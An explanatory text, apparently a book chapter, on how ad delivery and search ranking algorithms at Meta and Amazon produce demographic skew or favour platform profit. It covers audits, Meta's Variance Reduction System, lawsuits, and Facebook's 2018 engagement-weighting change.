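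The team then ran realistic ads for 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each. Facebook reports the gender of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list both race and address. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the property advertised.

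All the job ads ran at the same time with the same budget and audience, so they faced the same competition, and differences in their delivery had to come from how Facebook treated their content. After the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company said the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination, but this experiment provided some. The experiment could not show whether men were more likely to click on the lumber ads or better qualified for the jobs.

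### Jobs with the same qualifications

Qualifications matter because US employment law allows employers to advertise to people who meet the genuine requirements of a job. Facebook could therefore argue that its software had merely found the most suitable people. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence with pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces differ:

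| Job | Company with more men | Company with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive, a car dealer | Reeds Jewelers |

A person who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries, so the Domino's and Instacart ads should reach similar audiences if the platform is matching people to jobs by qualification. The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on each platform, Facebook and LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook tests, the ad for the company that employed relatively more women also reached relatively more women. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the nine LinkedIn tests, and barely so in that one.

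LinkedIn's result is encouraging but less certain. The researchers had to infer gender from the viewer's county, and LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 43% of the people who saw the ads. Some of the tests on LinkedIn also had only a few hundred viewers, too few to detect a small skew reliably.

The advertiser's choice of objective makes some difference to the skew, but much of it comes from the platform. Imana and colleagues first ran their Facebook tests with an objective that has the platform look for people likely to act on the ad. They then repeated the tests with the "reach" objective, which has the platform show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine tests still showed significant skew.

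The paired jobs rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in preference. Women may prefer working for Instacart, and a model that learned this would predict accurately. But such a preference is not a qualification, and it may itself reflect who already does the job. Imana and colleagues argue that relying on it could be unlawful even if it brings in more clicks.

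### The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

In 2022 the US Department of Justice and Meta settled a case about discrimination in housing ads. Meta agreed to make the racial and gender makeup of the people who saw each ad closer to that of the people eligible to see it. To do this, it built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it introduced for housing ads in 2023 and then voluntarily extended to job and credit ads.

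The settlement counts impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one person. It compares two shares for every group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad impressions, from every advertiser, that people in the ad's target audience received over the past 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of this particular ad's impressions.

The eligible ratio gives heavier users more weight. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women see twice as many ads, women's eligible ratio is two-thirds. Variance is then half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

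Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

For race, the sum covers four groups. Here is a hypothetical housing ad:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| White | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.20. The formula halves this sum because each misplaced impression is counted twice, once for the group that gained it and once for the group that lost it. The variance is therefore 0.10, meaning that 10% of the impressions would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible ratios.

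To reduce variance, Meta changes the bids. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta's engineers, describe a multiplier applied to the part of the score that depends on the bid:

Total value = bid × multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality

In the opening example, a multiplier of 1.6 would raise the job ad's value for a woman from 0.10 to 0.16, enough to beat the rival's 0.15. A multiplier of 0.7 would lower its value for a man from 0.20 to 0.14, so it would lose. The real multipliers are fixed and based on past auctions. The upward one brings a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time, and the downward one sends it to the bottom about 85% of the time.

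The software that chooses between them receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and the latest measurement of which groups the ad has under-served, but not the user's race or gender. It can still work because behaviour gives clues to both, as it did with Netflix's thumbnails. Meta still needs group totals to measure variance. It uses the gender people report on their profiles and estimates probabilities for race from surname and postcode, then adds random noise to protect privacy. One model handles gender and another handles race, and if their outputs differ, the system does not raise the bid.

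In a two-week trial, the version that moved bids both up and down cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The version that only raised bids cut it by 54% for gender and 30% for race.

The settlement sets coverage targets, which are the percentages of housing ads that must stay within a given variance over each four-month period:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
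|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, checks whether Meta meets them. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates variance and coverage from totals that Meta sends, but it has no access to internal data and runs no test ads. It could therefore catch errors in Meta's calculations more easily than errors in the totals.

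### An outside test of Meta's system

Imana, Shen and colleagues carried out the first independent test in 2025. They ran two copies of each ad and labelled one as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on. The ads were really for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would break Meta's rules. With six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and gender, they had 36 pairs.

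Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the VRS, but below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Gender variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 tests, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads run with the VRS on. This is partly circular, because any set of similar numbers will lie close to its own average. But with the VRS on, an ad for a hair product associated with Black women and an ad for golf reached similar audiences, which they would not normally do, so the system works in the sense the settlement requires.

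The VRS also reduced the average ad's reach by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. The two copies of each ad went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, so competition may have differed between them, but most of the 36 pairs showed effects in the same direction. For the hair product, four of the six comparisons showed what philosophers call levelling down, in which a gap closes without anyone gaining. Both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS on. The settlement permits this because it limits the gap between groups without setting a minimum reach for ads.

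Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. Suppose Facebook shows a housing ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the ad's gender variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman saw it.

The coverage targets also treat every ad above the minimum size alike. Meta could meet them while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected, and a few large campaigns account for most ad impressions. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using public data on 32,867 US political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The targets allow 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit on racial variance. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. The researchers offer this as a hypothetical and have no evidence that Meta exempts large ads. They recommend separate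 targets for small and large campaigns, which would prevent such an exemption.

### Splitting the budget

An advertiser can also correct skew by giving each group a separate budget. Imana, Shen and colleagues divided $20 equally among campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the result with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. Across 36 comparisons, splitting the budget nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. The losses under the VRS therefore come from how Meta built it, and fairer delivery can cost less.

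For job and housing ads on Facebook, however, advertisers can't do this themselves. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to include women by running separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform rejected the ad because US law forbids aiming a job ad at one sex. The law is meant to stop employers from excluding women. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, but Meta could split budgets for them using the same estimates of race that it uses for the VRS.

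Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting with a state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted equal numbers of men and women to see its ads. The audience of its existing campaign, which aimed to maximize clicks, was 55.0% male among people whose gender Google had inferred. The audience of a second campaign, which aimed to maximize useful visits to the agency's website, was 48.6% male.

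Google labels many users' gender as "unknown", and campaigns aimed only at men or only at women exclude them. These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason to include them. Google does not let advertisers target unknown users alone, so the researchers alternated between running a campaign for women alongside one for men and unknown users, and running a campaign for men alongside one for women and unknown users.

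| Campaign | Original male share | Single-gender campaigns | Campaigns including unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Maximizing useful visits | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Including unknown users cost less than targeting a single gender but more than the original campaigns. Corpus and Koenecke call it a middle ground between cost and skew, but it had very little effect on the click campaign, where the change from 55.0% to 54.7% is well within the margin of error. The new campaigns also ran for only six weeks, in a different season from the original 31. Single-gender targeting had more effect on the click campaign but made the other campaign skew towards men. Women cost more to reach, so equal budgets did not buy equal views, and an advertiser who wants equal views has to keep adjusting how the budget is split.

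### Job, credit and college ads

The coverage targets apply only to housing ads. To see how the VRS treats other ads, Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the hair-product ad again, labelled first as a job ad and then as a credit ad. Without any label, its audience was 60% to 65% Black. The housing label lowered this to about 43% or 44%, but with the job and credit labels it stayed between 55% and 60%. This suggests that the voluntary version of the VRS is much weaker than the one the settlement requires, although a test of one ad, repeated three times, can't show how Meta treats job ads in general.

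*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested education ads, which the system did not cover at the time. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have a record of recruiting Black students heavily, and their students tend to earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere, so the possible harm in this case comes from seeing an ad too often.

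The researchers paired each of three for-profit colleges with a public one that also took most applicants and offered online degrees. They ran each pair of ads twice with plain pictures of a campus or logo. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, a statistically significant difference in five. The skew grew when the ads used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which included students' faces. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example, it rose from 7 percentage points in one test with plain pictures to 11 in one with the colleges' own. The tests could not rule out that Black users were more familiar with some of the for-profit colleges, but Meta's software delivered the paired ads to different audiences even though they had the same targeting.

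The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., sued Meta over this kind of skew in February 2025. The group alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users, in breach of the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws. Meta asked the court to dismiss *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, but a judge allowed the case to proceed later that year.

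A central question in such cases is who is responsible. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what others publish on them, including ads. The audits strengthen the argument that skewed delivery is Meta's own act, because the advertisers had asked for balanced audiences. Meta's responsibility is still open to dispute when the advertiser has asked for clicks and the groups click at different rates.

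### Decisions in Europe and the end of court oversight

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had unlawfully discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Both called the discrimination indirect, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Both cases drew on test ads run by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found that Facebook showed ads for jobs such as mechanic mostly to men and for jobs such as preschool teacher mostly to women. Neither equality body can force Meta to change its system, though a court may take their findings into account. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision.

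In a broader defence, Timmaraju and colleagues at Meta write that even experts have struggled to define fairness in an advertising auction, and that some definitions contradict each other. This is true, and the settlement's choice to count impressions rather than people shows how much depends on the definition. But the difficulty of defining fairness does not explain why Meta would correct the same ad so much less when it is labelled "job" instead of "housing".

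Court oversight of the US settlement was due to end in June 2026. Once it ends, Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets that the outside reviewer checks. Housing law still applies, but someone has to bring a case. Federal agencies have less reason to do so than in 2022, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that most of these audits measure. Without a new agreement or a court order, Meta can decide how strongly to correct the delivery of housing ads, as it already does for job and credit ads.

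## Amazon's product search and Amazon's own profit

Amazon runs the largest online shop in the United States and competes with other sellers there by offering goods under its own brands. It also charges those sellers commission and fees for advertising and delivery. Because Amazon earns more from some products than from others, its search engine can rank more profitable products above better matches for the shopper. Rival sellers may then lose sales, and shoppers may pay more or end up with a worse product.

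This differs from discrimination in job or housing ads, because being an independent battery maker is not a protected characteristic like race or sex. Shops have also long given their own brands good shelf space. The objection to Amazon comes mainly from competition law, where the question is whether a dominant company is using its position to shut out rivals or overcharge customers. A ranking that favours profitable products could also harm a protected group if, for instance, businesses owned by women had less to spend on ads. The main studies of Amazon's rankings did not examine who owned the businesses.

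### How profit can change the order

A platform that cares about both relevance and profit could use this score:

Score = relevance + (weight × platform's margin)

The margin is what the platform earns from a sale, including any fees. Suppose someone searches for a water bottle. An independent brand's bottle has a relevance of 0.90 and earns the platform $1. The platform's own bottle has a relevance of 0.80 and earns $3. A gym bag has a relevance of 0.30, but its seller pays for advertising, so it earns $10.

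| Weight on margin | Independent bottle | Platform's own bottle | Gym bag | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Independent bottle |
| 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Platform's own bottle |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.30 | Gym bag |

The platform's own bottle overtakes the independent one once the weight passes 0.05, and the gym bag takes first place just above 0.07. A small weight only reorders products that are almost equally good, so shoppers lose little. The independent seller can still lose a lot, because shoppers look mostly at the top of the list.

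A platform could also rank purely by expected revenue, as in the earlier example of the two kettles. Under this rule, which appears in Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Recommender Systems II* (2022), an item half as likely to sell as another ranks higher if it earns more than twice as much per sale.

Amazon has not published its ranking formula, and it denies favouring its own products. It can pursue profit without including it in the ranking score, by reserving places on the page. Researchers therefore examine the search results for signs of three practices: ranking Amazon's own brands higher, selling places to advertisers, and rewarding sellers who pay Amazon to deliver their goods. Economists call it self-preferencing when a platform favours its own products or services.

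### Amazon's own brands

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, ran 11,342 popular searches on Amazon in January 2021, from Washington, D.C., without logging in. Its report *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) focuses on the 3,492 searches whose first page included Amazon's own brands or brands sold only on Amazon. These products made up 5.8% of the listings but took first place in 19.5% of the searches. Competing brands took first place about as often (20.8%), although they made up 76.9% of the listings. Sponsored products took first place in the remaining searches.

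Much of Amazon's advantage came from products labelled "featured from our brands", which made up 83.9% of its products in first place. Amazon told The Markup that these were "merchandising placements", not search results or ads, and that it did not favour its brands in search. Shoppers, however, saw the labelled products in the same grid as everything else. Excluding these placements reduces the imbalance but does not remove it, since Amazon's products would still have about 13% of the remaining unsponsored first places, against about 7% of unsponsored listings.

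The Markup then tested whether quality could explain the order. It trained a model on 1,415 pairs of products to predict which of the top two unsponsored products Amazon had put first. The model used each product's star rating, number of reviews, popularity measured by clicks, who sold and shipped it, and whether it was an Amazon brand. It was right 73.2% of the time. Removing the brand information reduced this to 63.5%, while removing any other single factor lowered it by at most 3.3 percentage points.

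The Markup did not control for price in this test, because pack sizes varied, or for sales and return rates, which it could not see. It also counted the labelled placements as unsponsored, so the model may mostly have learned that Amazon often reserved the first spot for itself.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used real shoppers' searches, which Amazon can personalise. In 2022, a browser extension recorded 3,019 searches by 184 frequent Amazon customers, with 228,281 results in total. The researchers estimated how much higher Amazon's brands and sponsored products appeared than other products in the same search:

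| Comparison | Amazon brands | Sponsored products |
|---|---|---|
| No controls for product characteristics | 6.2 places higher | 7.1 places higher |
| With controls | 3.8 places higher | 6.6 places higher |
| With controls, only searches that included an Amazon brand | 2.9 places higher | 8.3 places higher |

The controls covered price, ratings, stock, delivery speed and fees, and how closely the product's title matched the search. They reduced the gap because Amazon's brands tend to be cheaper and have more reviews, which would help any product. Adding a control for well-known brands such as Duracell and Heinz made almost no difference. The remaining advantage could be favouritism or could reflect things the researchers couldn't see, such as how often people click on a product and buy it.

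Statistical controls can also hide favouritism. If good placement helped Amazon's brands get their reviews, comparing Amazon's products only with others that have the same number of reviews will understate the advantage.

### Ads and the US lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in September 2023. The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023) reports the FTC's allegation that Amazon favours its own products in search even when it knows competing products are better.

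The complaint also says that Amazon filled its search results with ads it knew were irrelevant. According to GeekWire, it alleges that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told managers to accept more "defects", Amazon's internal term for such ads. Vice quotes an example in which buck urine was the first sponsored result in a search for water bottles. Fortune (2023) reports that the FTC alleges ads brought in more revenue than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. Proof of these allegations would show that Amazon knowingly gave up relevance for profit, which rankings alone can't establish.

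Selling places in search results also raises sellers' costs. *Amazon puts its own “brands” first above better-rated products* (Jeffries and Yin, 2021) describes a seller who spent $40,000 a month on Amazon ads while trying to get a coffee grinder into the first three results. If sales count towards a product's rank, the sales from ads can also improve its unpaid position later, which pressures competitors to advertise too. Amazon's advertising revenue reached $68.6 billion in 2025, though this includes video ads and ads on other websites (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit*, 2026).

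Another part of the case concerns the Buy Box, the panel on a product page that names the default seller. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claim that Amazon disqualifies a seller's offer from the Buy Box if Amazon finds a lower price on another site. The FTC and the states suing alongside it claim that Amazon's pricing rules cost US consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

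A federal judge in Seattle, John Chun, is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. In November 2026, each side filed its response to the other's last major pretrial requests, which will help determine which claims and expert evidence he hears. The trial date could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether delays to a California case against Amazon should also delay the federal trial. Chun will consider liability and remedies in separate proceedings, according to Tech Policy Press.

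In August 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed another suit against Amazon, this one over the price of its search ads. Amazon had told advertisers that the winner of an auction would pay one cent more than the next-highest bid, so a seller who bid $2.00 for a click against a rival's $1.20 would pay $1.21. The FTC alleges that Amazon began adding a hidden surcharge in 2019, and that by 2024 the winners of auctions for its main type of search ad were paying their full bid, $2.00 in this example, about 80% of the time.

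According to News From The States, Amazon replied that the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, and that its pricing method let it choose more relevant ads over those with higher bids. But a flat average doesn't show what advertisers would have paid without the surcharge.

### Delivery and the European rules

Shoppers like fast delivery, so it is harder to tell whether Amazon unfairly rewards sellers for using its delivery service. A neutral ranking would reward fast delivery no matter which company provided it. In The Markup's data, competing brands sold and shipped by other companies made up 5.8% of listings, the same share as Amazon's own brands. They took first place in 4.2% of searches, compared with 19.5% for Amazon's brands, and appeared mostly in the lower rows. Slower delivery could explain some of this. Leaving out who shipped the product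 reduced the accuracy of The Markup's model by only 1.3 percentage points.

The European Commission began investigating in 2020 whether Amazon favoured its own offers and those of sellers who used its delivery service. In December 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Amazon. Amazon agreed to treat all sellers equally when choosing the offer in the Buy Box, and to show a second offer if it differed enough in price or delivery. It agreed to apply neutral conditions for selling through Prime, its subscription delivery service, and to let Prime sellers choose their own carriers. It also agreed not to use other sellers' private data to compete with them. These commitments mostly affect which seller gets the sale on a product page, and have less effect on the order of search results.

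The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the European Commission, from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, including in search results. The Commission designated Amazon in September 2023 and gave it until March 2024 to comply. Because the ban is on favouring the gatekeeper's own products and services, it does not obviously prevent Amazon from selling the top search position to an independent seller.

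Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on Amazon's sites for 22 countries to look for an effect. At first, Amazon's brands appeared about 30 places higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and Prime status. About two months after the designation, this advantage suddenly fell to about 20 places, while the positions of other major brands hardly changed. These figures are larger than those of Farronato and colleagues partly because Waldfogel used fewer controls.

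The sudden fall is better evidence of favouritism than the size of the gap, because the appeal of Amazon's products is unlikely to change so quickly. It is less clear that the European law caused the fall, because the advantage fell by about as much outside the EU and the FTC sued Amazon in the same month as the designation. Individual Amazon products fell by only about two places on average. Most of the change came from which Amazon products appeared in the results at all, and their share of listings fell by about a third. Amazon may have stopped promoting some products or stopped selling them.

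### Whether shoppers would leave

In its 2024 report on compliance with the European law, Amazon said that it had "no incentive" to favour its own products, because it would then lose the trust of customers and sellers. This is partly right, because a platform with useless results would eventually lose its customers. But a platform can profit from worse results if enough customers stay. Suppose it earns $1.00 per visit, and adding ads raises this to $1.20. It earns more overall as long as it loses fewer than one visit in six.

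Competition therefore restrains a platform most when shoppers notice poor results and can easily shop elsewhere. Anyone would notice buck urine in the results for water bottles, but few people will notice that a slightly better battery is on the second page. In 72% of the searches that Farronato and colleagues recorded in 2022, shoppers didn't go beyond the first page. A survey for The Markup found that only 17% of US adults expected the first unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's brands.

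Shoppers also have few alternatives of similar size. According to The Markup's 2021 report, Amazon had about 40% of US online purchases, and Walmart, its nearest competitor, had 5%. A rival site could charge sellers lower fees so that they could lower their prices there. But if those sellers would then lose the Buy Box on Amazon, as the FTC claims, they have a reason not to cut prices.

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from a randomly chosen group of shoppers for eight weeks. Amazon's share of visits to shopping sites was about 53% whether or not shoppers could see its brands. But using an economic model, the researchers estimated that removing the brands reduced shoppers' consumer surplus, the value they get from a purchase beyond what they pay, by 5.5%.

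This suggests that a platform can become somewhat less useful without driving people away quickly. But the margin of error was nearly four percentage points, large enough to hide the two-point shift away from Amazon that the model predicted. Shoppers might also take longer than eight weeks to change their habits.

In the same study, Amazon's brands ranked about two places higher than expected, even after the researchers allowed for appeal that ratings and prices don't capture. But moving them down would have slightly reduced consumer surplus, because some shoppers particularly like them. That is a better defence of Amazon than the claim that it has no incentive. One of the researchers, Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after they finished the work.

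The model covers only short-term effects, so it leaves out any new products that competitors might introduce if they were more visible. It also doesn't estimate what shoppers would gain from fewer ads, although in the 2022 data sponsored products got a bigger boost than Amazon's own brands.

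## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new objective for the News Feed, the ranked list of posts where users spend most of their time on the platform. Product managers' goal changed from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. Facebook measured success by what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. By spring 2019, its own researchers were reporting that political parties had responded by becoming more negative on Facebook.

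The case is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed many internal documents in 2021. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used such documents to trace the change from its planning to later attempts to fix it.

### Why Facebook changed the objective

Zuckerberg publicly justified the change on the grounds of users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than contact with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that time on the site and some kinds of engagement would fall.

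According to internal papers, Facebook also made the switch because engagement was falling. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. They never established the cause, though they suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from ordinary people. The company quickly drew up the MSI plan in December 2017, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

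These two reasons don't conflict in principle, because if friends write to each other more, they may be happier and Facebook may keep its users. But comments are only a proxy for well-being.

### The points

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

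Hagey and Horwitz also put replies to event invitations at up to 30 points, while a CNN report carried by KEYT puts them at 15. According to CNN, Facebook based the scale on experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The points therefore reflected how well an interaction encouraged people to keep posting, which was the business problem, and the experiments did not test whether anyone found the interaction meaningful.

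Narayanan has pieced together the ranking formula from the leaked papers and Facebook's public descriptions. It is an additive score with one extra term:

MSI score = affinity × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

The weights are the points above, and affinity is an estimate of how close the user is to the person or page that posted. Facebook included affinity to favour posts from friends and family even when other posts would draw more engagement.

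Suppose a user might see a cousin's wedding photo or a news page's post about gun control. These probabilities are invented:

| | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score before affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.85 |
| Gun-control post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.15 |

If every interaction counted equally, the photo would score three times as much as the gun-control post. With Facebook's points, the photo comes first only if its affinity is at least 1.36 times that of the news page. The user is more likely to respond to the photo, but the gun-control post is more likely to start an argument, and comments earn more points than likes.

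The score also counted interactions further down the sharing chain, which Facebook called "downstream MSI". A post was more likely to appear in someone's feed if the system predicted that other people, including strangers, would comment on it or share it after that person passed it on. As a simplified example, suppose the user has a 2% chance of resharing the gun-control post, and each reshare would lead to four comments by other people. That adds 0.02 × 4 × 30 = 2.4 points, twice as much as the user's own predicted responses.

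### Early results and complaints

In tests from August 2018, the new ranking did much of what the company wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and researchers found those posts more trustworthy. But many users surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse. According to one internal memo, the drawbacks of emphasizing comments and reshares outweighed the benefits.

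In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

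He had a commercial interest in saying so, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart had fallen by 46%. Facebook intended publishers to lose some traffic when it favoured friends over them. But he also admitted in the email that BuzzFeed was under pressure to publish worse material, which went against the company's interest.

Political parties gave Facebook similar accounts. In April 2019 two of its researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, a change the team explicitly attributed to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. The researchers heard comparable complaints from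 parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

This testimony comes from people explaining their own bad behaviour, and the Polish figures are one team's estimate. The security company Constella Intelligence found 43% more insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and society over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which would have made political debate angrier under any ranking.

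Evidence from outside the company also fails to isolate the algorithm's effect. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had become more prominent on Facebook, and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab pointed out at the time that this material might have become more prominent without a boost from the algorithm.

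Facebook's analysis of reshares is stronger evidence because it compares posts within the system. Company researchers found that misinformation, abuse and violent material were far more common among reshared posts than among other posts. A score that ranks posts higher when they are likely to be reshared will therefore tend to promote such material, even if nobody designed it to.

### The fixes and their cost in engagement

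In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. It made similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

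Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, which had begun as a measure of whether the feed was good for people, was now a reason to keep a feature that the company's own tests had linked to false content.

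Narayanan reports that Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight of comments high. He suspects that this second attempt also backfired, because divisive posts reliably get comments. A former social media producer at Fox News has described posting divisive material for that purpose. Nobody outside the company can check whether the change backfired without later documents. Researchers tested a more drastic step during the 2020 US election, when they removed reshared posts from some users' feeds.

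Facebook also surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained a model to predict their answers. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be in the "bad for the world" group. The first version of the system pushed down objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company introduced a weaker version. The fall in visits was a cost to Facebook because it sells advertising, but it does not prove that users were worse off, since they may have been satisfied sooner.

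In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president for News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. This was close to what the integrity staff had argued for two years, but it applied only to politics, not the whole feed.

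### The "angry" reaction

The weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions attracted the most attention. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 Facebook treated "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions as worth five likes each. The company reasoned that posts with many emoji reactions kept people engaged. But Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. People who followed this advice were unknowingly signalling that they wanted more posts of that kind.

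The weight came down in stages:

- In 2019 staff proposed reducing the value of emoji reactions, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. One employee described this as caution about treating some emotions differently from others.
- In 2020 Facebook cut the emoji reactions to 1.5 times the value of a like.
- Later it reduced "angry" to zero, so that an angry reaction no longer raised a post's score at all.

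After the last step, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The change had no effect on engagement, according to a blogger's summary, *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If that is right, Facebook had tolerated some of the harm for several years without any measurable benefit.

Critics objected that the newspaper had overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all five new reactions had the same weight. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", the least popular of the set, so "love" had much more influence on the feed overall. Both points are correct, and they show that Facebook didn't single out anger for a reward. But the weight could still have done harm, because a feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions may supply most of the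 emoji points on a post that mostly enrages people. Comments, at 30 points each, probably mattered more than any emoji.

Facebook also had trouble pushing down a post that already had a very high score. Halving the score of a post with 1,000 points still leaves it far ahead of posts with 100. This kind of penalty therefore fails for the posts with the most engagement, which are often the ones causing concern.

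### Meta's reply and the limits of the documents

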